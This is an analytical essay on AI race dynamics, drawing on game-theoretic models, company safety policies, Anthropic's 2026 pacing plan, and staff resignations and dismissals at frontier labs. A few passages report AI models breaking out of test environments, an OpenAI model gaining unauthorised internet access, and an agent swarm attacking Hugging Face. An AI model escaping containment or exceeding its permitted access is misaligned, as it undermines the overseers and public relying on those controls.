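Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All *n* teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, it faces a gain and a loss:

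- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more than losing to an equally safe rival, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ.
- It had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

The gain from cutting safety shrinks as safety falls, because winning with a dangerous AI is worth less. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*). If μ is at least *en*, they don't cut at all. Adding a team makes every team less careful, because each team's precautions are less likely to matter.

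Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, or everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 3 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 3 teams, *e* = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 33% | 60% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 50% | 67% | 25% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 67% | 32% |

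When enmity is at its maximum, each new competitor raises the risk. But if a third team's arrival somehow halved the enmity among the teams, the risk would be no higher than with two teams at maximum enmity, and usually lower. A careful newcomer can therefore calm this race, but only if it makes the other teams mind losing less.

More teams can also make the race safer if ability matters a lot and each team knows only its own ability. With μ = 5 and *e* = ½, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others.

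The table also suggests that teams are safest when they know least about each other, which is a problem for anyone who wants companies to be more open. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety. However, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites a later model in which publishing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in a fierce race that a team can almost certainly win by cutting corners.

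The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* differ only in ability, so the model covers the effect of adding a competitor, but not the effect of adding one that cares more about safety than the others.

### When holding back makes sense

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simpler game, in which two sides each decide whether to race. They start with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume, then revise them.

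| | Payoff to A, as supporters of racing see it | Payoff to A, revised |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 | 5 |
| Only A races | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only B races | 0 | 0 |

The original payoffs create a prisoner's dilemma. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by not racing. If B doesn't race, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by not racing. A therefore does better by racing in either case, and so does B. Both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if neither raced.

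Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both sides race, because haste makes a catastrophe more likely. They also lower the payoff for racing alone, because the winner might not stay ahead for long if others can steal its model or sabotage its data centres. They raise the payoff when neither side races, because the two could then cooperate on safety. These changes turn the game into a stag hunt, in which each side does best by holding back as long as it trusts the other to do the same.

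The argument depends on the last of these changes. After the first two, the payoffs are 3, 3, 1 and 0, so A does equally well racing or holding back if B holds back, and still does better racing if B races. Holding back becomes the better choice only if cooperation is worth more than winning alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers to rely only on the order of the numbers. Taken literally, though, the revised payoffs mean that A should hold back if it thinks the chance that B will do the same is more than one in three.

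A careful developer can calm a race by making its rivals more confident that it will hold back if they do. It can also intensify the race if rivals expect it to compete, since they then have good reason to compete too. Anthropic has sent both signals to China. Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement with China on AI safety while keeping its controls on chip exports, and Anthropic argues elsewhere that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment". Export controls can gain time by slowing China down, but a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the Americans want an agreement that keeps China behind.

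### Helping the more careful developer

Jensen and colleagues do allow one developer to be more careful than another. In their model, two developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. Spending on safety makes a disaster less likely, but safety may cost more as the system becomes more capable. Jensen and colleagues then give one developer cheaper computing power and calculate how both respond. An investor who funds a careful company, or an engineer who joins one, gives that company a similar advantage.

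In the main version, the careful developer is the one who believes safety is hard to achieve. If its rival thinks safety is almost effortless, subsidising the careful developer is safer than subsidising the rival. But if the rival is only slightly less careful, subsidising the rival can be safer. Even the result for large differences fails if every developer in the race, not just the winner, might cause a disaster.

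Jensen and colleagues also tried defining the careful developer as the one that thinks a disaster would harm it more. In many cases it was then better to subsidise the less careful developer, because a careful one gives up less safety to compete. A careless developer that falls behind is more likely to cut its safety spending to catch up, so widening the gap can be dangerous.

A very large subsidy has a different effect. If it puts one developer so far ahead that nobody can compete, that developer can concentrate on safety, and the risk falls towards zero. No frontier company is that far ahead. In Amodei's account, the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

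Jensen and colleagues based these results on many numerical examples, not a proof. They also assumed that developers value safety only because a disaster would hurt them, and they acknowledge that someone who cared purely about safety would act differently. The results suggest that being a little more careful than the competition isn't enough to justify joining it, so it matters a great deal how careful Anthropic has been and whether others have followed.

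### How company safety policies spread

Anthropic's best evidence that other developers follow its lead is its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels, and Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months later, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three companies said they would test models for particular dangerous abilities and strengthen their safeguards when a model crossed a threshold.

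The order suggests imitation, but METR (then called ARC Evals) and governments were also pushing companies to adopt safety policies. METR had helped Anthropic develop its policy and was promoting the idea to others. The British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments they would publish similar frameworks.

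An organisation without a frontier model could therefore have supplied the idea for the policy and much of the pressure to adopt it, as METR did to some extent. But only a developer could have adopted it first and shown its rivals that customers and investors didn't leave.

Amodei says good practices also spread through recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the effects are usually good but worries that some candidates name a practice mainly because they want to fit in at Anthropic. Amodei is also describing rivals' interest in a practice, not their adoption of it.

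### How the policies loosened

Companies have also loosened these policies, usually by making their own precautions depend on what others do. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to relax the restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024, Anthropic added that it might lower its required safeguards if any other developer was about to cross a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. OpenAI added a similar provision to its framework in April 2025.

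In May 2025, shortly before it launched Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its most dangerous models to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it gave up its promise to stop unilaterally. The new policy separates the precautions Anthropic will take whatever its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. In return, the company committed to regular public risk reports, which METR has since reviewed.

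Anthropic's main reason was that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do frontier research. It also said that tests were less decisive than it had hoped, and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone.

Critics reply that a promise to stop is most useful when competition is intense, which is when Anthropic dropped it. The provisions about rivals are also a problem, because if every company will lower its safeguards once another has, one careless company can release all the others from their promises. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* reach their dangerous equilibrium in much the same way, each cutting safety a little in response to the others.

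The policies still affect what companies do. As a precaution, Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter protections than its earlier models, before establishing that the model needed them. But any rival that copied Anthropic's 2023 policy now has a more permissive version to follow.

### Did Anthropic speed up the field?

Some critics of Anthropic start with its founders' earlier work at OpenAI. Amodei worked on GPT-2 there, and he and several other future founders then worked on GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. In January 2020, a group that included Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish showed that language models improve predictably as developers increase the models' size, training data and computing power. That gave companies a reason to spend far more on training. OpenAI did hold back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months because it feared misuse. This history is relevant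 to the founders' judgement, but it can't show what Anthropic itself has done.

Anthropic may have hastened the chatbot boom without releasing anything. In 2022 it held back the first version of Claude, but Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had helped persuade OpenAI's leaders to launch ChatGPT quickly. If that is right, Anthropic intensified the race even while holding back its product, because OpenAI was reacting to what it thought a rival might do.

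Anthropic later stopped trailing its competitors. When it released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, it said the model beat GPT-4 on most common tests. Some observers were upset because they had understood that the company would not advance the frontier, although its published policies contained no such promise. Its models are now among the strongest on the market.

Amodei writes that a leading company can pull others upwards with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes Anthropic's record justifies its strategy, and says the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. But he also concedes that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that isn't in front. Mowshowitz argues from this that Anthropic could accept less influence in order to speed the field up less. He also thinks the standards Anthropic calls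 the "top" are still woefully inadequate, which makes speeding up the field to gain influence a worse trade.

Nobody can observe how the field would have developed without Anthropic, and it is hard even to guess. Its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and made that company more careful, or helped it build better models sooner. Their investors might have funded a less cautious start-up. Today's narrow gaps between companies are a poor guide to Anthropic's effect. Judging by those gaps, the best remaining models would be only a few months behind if Anthropic closed tomorrow, but they may be so good partly because their developers have spent five years competing with it.

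A calming effect is also easier to document than an accelerating one, because a company that copies a safety policy publishes it with a date, while a company that launches a product two months early for fear of a rival rarely announces the reason. Even so, the evidence that Anthropic sped up the field is somewhat better than the evidence that it calmed it, at least up to 2025. Its chief executive admits that leading the field speeds it up, while governments and METR share the credit for the safety policies, and Anthropic has dropped the most demanding promise in its own. The size of both effects is unknown.

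### The pacing plan

In 2026 Anthropic tried to slow the race directly. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September because AI was speeding up its own development and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of agents with greater abilities could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

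1. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, with some way to verify compliance.

Anthropic could take only the first step alone, and it promised to do so. The second requires competitors to agree to slow down together, which may break antitrust law, so Amodei wants governments to support such an agreement.

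*Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reported that rivals Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis agreed, each writing that AI development should be slower. The four biggest companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). That week, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that others in the technology industry objected to a coordinated slowdown.

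A company without a frontier model could hardly have produced this response. Campaigners had been asking for a slowdown for years, and none of the American chief executives Tegmark invited had signed the 2025 call for a ban, although that was a much stronger demand. Altman matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators the same day, which is the kind of imitation that Amodei's strategy predicts, though OpenAI's terms later proved narrower. But public alarm over the Hugging Face attack also helped Amodei, as did an Anthropic employee's resignation in protest a few days earlier.

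Endorsements of a slower pace have not yet led companies to slow down. On 29 November, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model's abilities, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Amodei had most wanted to slow this kind of self-improvement.

### The proposed law and the charge of regulatory capture

The next day Amodei published a second essay, asking Congress to write the plan into law. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block training or release if the risk was unacceptable. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. Companies would also have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model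 to improve later ones. The government would control the overall pace by holding back models that reached certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety.

Reports of the reaction seem to conflict. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". But *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) adds that OpenAI's leaders want companies to prove their safety measures before they build smarter systems. Both accounts could be accurate, since a rival can ask for limits without supporting the ones Amodei proposes.

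David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, where an industry gets rules written for its own benefit. Someone can share this worry and still want regulation. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thought Trump was foolish to say that no regulation was needed, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

The charge fits parts of the plan. A large company can afford auditors and embedded evaluators more easily than a small one trying to catch up. The waiting period, however, would mostly restrict whoever has just trained the best model, which is often Anthropic. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and people harmed by AI to keep their existing rights to sue. A company that only wanted protection would probably have asked Congress to limit both.

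Lifland and colleagues, who don't train frontier models, wrote about a waiting period before Anthropic did, under the name "deployment lags", so coming up with the idea didn't require having a frontier model. Anthropic added an offer to go first. Lifland and colleagues prefer a different rule, which would limit how much computing power companies can use for AI research.

### What the pauses delayed

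Anthropic announced measures of its own with the second essay. According to Constantin, it postponed pretraining its next models from November until at least January, a delay of six weeks or more, to improve their alignment and protect their weights. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capabilities researchers. It also adopted a 14-day waiting period.

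Lifland's group estimated how much such measures would slow AI down. The figures for waiting periods are:

| Waiting period | Delay before AI can do all AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These estimates are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. They assume that developers keep to the rule throughout the period of rapid progress. The estimates for the longer wait also make the generous assumption that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

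By contrast, the group estimates that the six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it thinks the true delay is slightly longer. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. The two judgements are compatible because his is about Anthropic's position in the race and the group's is about when dangerous capabilities arrive. A rival could overtake Anthropic in six weeks, but Anthropic's researchers will keep improving their methods in the meantime, so the run that starts in January should be better than one started in November.

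Even these small delays may not slow the whole industry. If Anthropic waits two weeks and a rival is one week behind, the rival reaches the same point first, and the field is delayed by only a week. The pause in releases affects customers more than research, since Anthropic's staff can keep using unreleased models. Moving senior researchers into safety may do more good because it both slows capabilities research and speeds up safety research, but the size of that effect is hard to estimate.

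OpenAI also paused some of its work twice in 2026. Axios reported in August that the company was pausing some reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, when the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It resumed with stronger containment. The second pause began eight days after Altman had endorsed a slower pace, but the accident is enough to explain it. Losing 11 days of training need not delay the next model by 11 days if researchers use the time well.

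Only a company that trains frontier models can postpone training one, but this is a weak argument for starting such a company, because a company that never trained them would not have added to the race. A pause supports the building strategy if it persuades rivals to slow down too, or if a less careful company would otherwise have taken the same place and kept going.

### Commitments to the White House

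The American government has meanwhile obtained voluntary commitments from across the industry through the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed on 29 September 2026. Amodei writes that the accord advocates industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluation. On 3 December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Their deadline for minimum standards of internal control is 31 January 2027.

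The government needed the leading developers to sign, but it didn't necessarily need one of them to be unusually careful. The Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven companies in July 2023, before Anthropic published its scaling policy. Anthropic probably helped by making the request look reasonable, since once METR's staff were working there, its rivals could no longer easily say that outside evaluators were impractical.

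These commitments have not slowed AI development yet, and neither safety teams nor auditors limit how fast a company can develop AI. But the commitments could make a later slowdown easier to enforce. In the game Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe, a developer should hold back only if it has enough reason to believe its rivals are holding back too. Auditors inside each company could give it that reason.

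## How much can employees change a company from inside?

Auditors can report on what a frontier company does, but its employees build the models and could refuse to. They can also influence the company by producing research that managers adopt, writing internal policy, or serving on a board that can overrule the chief executive. If that fails, they can sign a letter with colleagues, take evidence to regulators or journalists, or resign. Managers who disagree will usually give way only if the employees would be hard to replace or might win public support.

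### Research and internal policy

Employees find it easiest to win changes that managers already want. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, a resignation letter from February 2026, Mrinank Sharma describes developing defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and getting them into production. He and his colleagues deserve credit for the defences, but Anthropic's scaling policy already called for stronger protection on models that could help people make biological weapons.

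Research that makes the product look bad is harder to publish. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025. According to The American Bazaar, he had reportedly complained in an internal message that the company was becoming more hesitant to publish research critical of AI use.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether an internal policy proposal succeeded. Sharma worked on making Anthropic more transparent to its own staff and wrote a document on strengthening its safety mission through "internal transparency and accountability". Confidentiality agreements prevent Sharma from sharing the document. In the letter, Sharma expresses pride in this work but also says that people at Anthropic "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

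Even seniority may not help much. Amodei led the GPT-3 project at OpenAI, but he says that the people at the top made the key decisions about governance, safety studies and releases. According to The Decoder, he left because he no longer believed that they were sincere. He now runs a rival company, so his account isn't neutral. But if he is right, leading the company's most important project gave him little say over how OpenAI used the result.

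### OpenAI's board

A director has formal power that an employee lacks. In 2017 the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, hoping to influence its approach to safety and governance. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and left in 2021. It is hard to name a decision that his presence changed, though a director's most useful objections may never become public. The grant also mattered less as OpenAI grew, and in 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion, more than 30 times as much.

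Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board in 2021. On 17 November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Employees had supplied much of the case against him. Ilya Sutskever, a director and the company's chief scientist, had sent the independent directors a long memo about Altman's conduct, based largely on material from the chief technology officer, Mira Murati.

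OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but their decision lasted less than a week. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who regretted his vote, signed it too. Altman returned, and Toner, Sutskever and a third director, Tasha McCauley, lost their seats.

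People still disagree about how much safety was the issue. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded that trust had broken down and that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Toner has since said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

OpenAI's staff gave the clearest example of what employees of a frontier company can do together when they brought back Sam Altman as chief executive. They had leverage because the company would have been worth little without them and they had somewhere else to go. They also had money at stake, since investors were about to buy employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Many may have trusted Altman more than the board, which barely explained its decision. Whatever their reasons, a cautious director can't rely on a board vote alone if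 the staff would rather leave than accept the result.

### The computing power promised to the superalignment team

OpenAI's superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, set out in 2023 to build an automated alignment researcher. OpenAI promised the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that July.

The promise covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the team's share of the total could shrink as the company grew. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and 400 two years later, the promised 20 units would be only 5% of the total. OpenAI apparently didn't provide even that much. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors, according to people familiar with its work. Leike resigned that month, saying the team had been "sailing against the wind" and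 struggling to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it.

The team's leaders were influential enough to get a public promise from OpenAI but couldn't make the company keep it. OpenAI had set no yearly amount of computing power that anyone could check, and it couldn't use the processors it gave the team for products.

### The resignations of 2024 and the right to criticise

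When he left OpenAI, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Eleven days later, OpenAI's board created a safety committee. Altman was a member until September, when OpenAI also said the committee could delay the release of a model. The resignations probably hastened these changes, although OpenAI didn't give them as the reason. Leike joined Anthropic, so his departure also strengthened a competitor's safety research.

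Former employees had a clearer success on a narrower complaint. OpenAI had been asking people who left to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, refused to sign when he left in April 2024, though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in *Vox* in May. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about them, but *Vox* then published company documents with his signature that allowed OpenAI to take back shares. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees it was releasing them from the agreements and would not take their shares.

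Former employees and Piper can take most of the credit for the new terms, because OpenAI had shown no sign of changing the old ones before Piper's report. They had documents to prove their complaint, and the company could fix the problem without giving up much. The change also benefited every employee with shares, including those who weren't worried about safety. The superalignment team had none of these advantages when it asked for processors.

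### The three dismissals of October 2026

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says the company objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

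Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule while doing what they thought their job required, and OpenAI may have enforced it more strictly because the information was embarrassing. It would help to know how the company treated other people who mishandled similar information. OpenAI had a comparable dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner for allegedly leaking information. He said a major reason was a memo he had sent the board about weak security.

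The dismissals could silence other employees even if OpenAI was right. The three wrote that they feared the way the dismissals were communicated had discouraged open disagreement on safety. A researcher who doesn't know what the company counts as a breach has good reason to tell evaluators less. The publicity doesn't seem to have given staff much more freedom, since OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research the next month still limited how employees could speak to the assessors.

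### Letters from staff

Google's employees won a major concession in 2018. About 4,000 of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew its contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons. But the project continued, with Palantir taking over much of the work, and Google dropped its promise in 2025.

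The letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. No single company could provide what it asked for. The letter said that the world "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in a blog post by Reece, 2026).

The letter had more than 1,100 signatures at first. By 9 September it had more than 1,300, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026).

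The letter's signatories came from several companies and asked a government for help, whereas nine-tenths of OpenAI's staff had threatened their own board in 2023. The letter could therefore do little to force a company to act, but it showed officials that worry was common among people who build AI. Marks, a signatory who leads a safety team at Anthropic, says that staff at many developers "desperately want to slow down".

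In September, Amodei linked to the letter and used its title as the name of his goal, so the letter at least gave him a phrase that people already knew. Nolan suggests that staff concern also contributed to training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, but both companies' models had just broken out of test environments, which was enough reason to pause.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. After three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, he wrote that neither was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". He thought their safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, though, as Stanciuc points out, he didn't call it fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't make such decisions alone.

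Coxon said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that a company under pressure would eventually have to cut corners, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He had been there for only four months, so he could describe what colleagues believed better than he could judge how the company had changed.

He had also given up money to leave. Anthropic's employees have to stay for six months before they own any of their shares, and he left two months before that. He still had OpenAI shares, which would probably lose value if governments took his advice. These financial interests make it less likely that he was exaggerating the danger to promote AI stocks, though they don't show that he was right.

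Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, compared with about 6 million for Leike's resignation and about 1 million for Sharma's, according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Some of that reach came from preparation. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with *The Wall Street Journal*, and Lambert (2026) suspects in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that he also asked advocacy groups to spread the word. Lambert calls this normal practice and thinks nobody expected the result. He also thinks the attack on Hugging Face and AI's recent breakthroughs had already made the public more willing to listen.

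People still working at Anthropic also confirmed what Coxon had said about their fears. Evan Hubinger, its head of alignment science, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. The warning became far more explosive after Hubinger's comments, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said AI companies could "nudge" models towards better behaviour but couldn't reliably align them.

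Hubinger and Marks stayed after Coxon resigned. Marks said he worked on safety at Anthropic because he hoped to make disaster less likely. Readers could dismiss one resignation as a personal grievance, but that was harder once the company's own alignment lead had agreed with Coxon. Hubinger's statement might have received little attention if Coxon hadn't resigned first.

### Did the resignation cause Amodei's essay?

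Four days later, Amodei published his plan for pacing AI development. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that mentions the resignation in its first sentence, and many readers probably assumed that the resignation led to the plan.

Amodei doesn't mention Coxon among his reasons for changing his mind. This omission proves little, because a chief executive might not want to admit that a junior employee had forced him to act. But other evidence suggests that he was already moving in this direction. When Coxon resigned, METR's staff had been working at Anthropic for almost a month, and embedded evaluators were the first step in Amodei's plan. Anthropic had also recently said that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", according to ABC11's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

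Someone could write a 3,800-word essay in four days, but companies rarely work out a new policy on outside access that quickly. Amodei had therefore probably decided on much of the plan before 8 September. The resignation may have affected when he published it and how strongly he worded it, and it almost certainly brought him more readers. A draft from August, or testimony from someone who helped write it, would settle the question.

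Coxon had suggested that the world might need a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, but Amodei still opposed a halt. On 13 September Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". The blogger paddo takes this to mean that Amodei agrees about the danger but refuses to let anyone else decide what to do about it. That is a little unfair, since Amodei proposes inviting outside evaluators into the company and asking governments to enforce limits, though the company would still be building advanced AI under his plan.

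Coxon can take more credit for the public's attention. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that interest in AI risk surged in the days after his post and that the chief executives' statements then added to it. Senator Ted Cruz called the thread "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI, but according to paddo, Sanders had started before Coxon resigned.

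### How companies change their employees

Spending years among a company's staff and earning its money can also affect the people who want to change it. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team there and left about three months before publishing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026). In it, Zarkesh writes that people who believe their company is more responsible than its rivals have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromises on safety. Zarkesh grew disturbed by how reluctant Anthropic seemed to make any decision that risked falling behind.

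According to a summary of the letter by the Chinese news site DoNews, when OpenAI published data from its pretraining, people at Anthropic tended to see a competitive tactic rather than a sincere attempt to cooperate. Zarkesh realised only after leaving how much this sort of reasoning had affected their own judgement. Coxon similarly told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China.

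An obvious weakness of this testimony is that the people Zarkesh met after leaving Anthropic could have influenced Zarkesh as much as the old colleagues had. Zarkesh spent the three months after leaving in hundreds of conversations with people outside the company, many of them in AI safety or the media, and was surprised by how far their own views had shifted. People who trust a company are also more likely to join it and stay, so a workforce can share an opinion even if nobody has changed their mind. To separate colleagues' influence from this self-selection, researchers would have to survey people before they joined and again a few years later, and compare them with people who had turned down similar jobs.

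Nolan reported in September that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. At $2 trillion, an employee who owned 0.001% of the company would have shares worth $20 million, and would lose $2 million if a pause reduced the company's value by 10%.

Research from other industries suggests that stakes like this affect people's judgement, often without their noticing:

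- Michael Steinman and colleagues (2001) asked 105 trainee doctors about gifts and promotions from drug companies. 61% said these didn't influence their own prescribing, but only 16% thought other doctors were equally unaffected.
- Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman (2010) had volunteers estimate the value of a company from the same information. Those on the seller's side gave higher figures than those on the buyer's, even when they were paid for accuracy.
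- Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017), who reviewed studies of drugs and medical devices for Cochrane, found that those sponsored by manufacturers were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions.
- Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal (2016) found that companies that misreported their finances gave ordinary employees more stock options while they were doing so. The companies that gave more were less likely to face a whistleblower.

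The last study is closest to the situation of AI company staff, but employees with stock options might keep quiet without believing that their company is behaving well. The experiment with volunteers is better evidence that a financial interest can change what people believe, although the stakes were tiny and the bias lasted only as long as the experiment.

Rich employees can still believe that AI is dangerous. Marks says that, in general, the more senior people at AI companies are more worried, and they usually own more shares. If money biases them, it may affect how they respond to the danger. An employee can sincerely fear extinction and still be too quick to conclude that the best protection is for their own company to win.

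**Colleagues.** Someone who joins a company to change its culture may also underestimate how much the company will change them. Suppose 99 employees think the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, and a newcomer thinks it is 30%. If everyone moves a tenth of the way towards the group's average each month, after a year the newcomer's estimate falls to about 16%, while the others' rises by about 0.14 percentage points. Real opinions don't change so mechanically, and a respected expert can persuade more people than an average colleague can. A large group of worried recruits, like the one Alexander hopes for, would also have much more effect than one.

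A company can also make its employees more alarmed about AI. Lambert, who thinks extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, finds many employees of frontier companies, especially Anthropic, "out of touch". He says his friends elsewhere agree that people there work with "a religious energy", and he believes this leads them to exaggerate how far AI can improve itself. Zarkesh also thinks that life at Anthropic distorts employees' judgement, but he expects it to make them too willing to push the technology forward. Both could be right, since a person who expects superintelligence soon has more reason to race for it.

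Companies have good reason to keep some secrets, but the confidentiality rules that protect those secrets can also hide evidence that a company is ignoring its own staff. The public then hears mostly from people who approve of the company, or from critics like Sharma who can't show their evidence. And employees who never see a colleague object may assume that nobody has.

### Safeguards for employees who disagree

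In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which proposed rules to make dissent safer. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also wanted companies to protect people who went public after other methods had failed, provided those people didn't reveal trade secrets unnecessarily.

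Whistleblowers in other industries need such protection too. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees exposed about 17% of them. In 82% of the cases where the employee was named, that person reported losing their job, leaving under pressure or having their responsibilities significantly changed.

A California law in force since January 2026 gives staff at frontier companies some of this protection. It bans retaliation against employees who report a catastrophic danger and requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. But its special protections apply only to people whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, so they might not have covered a pretraining researcher like Coxon. They also do little for an employee who reports that a legal activity is reckless.

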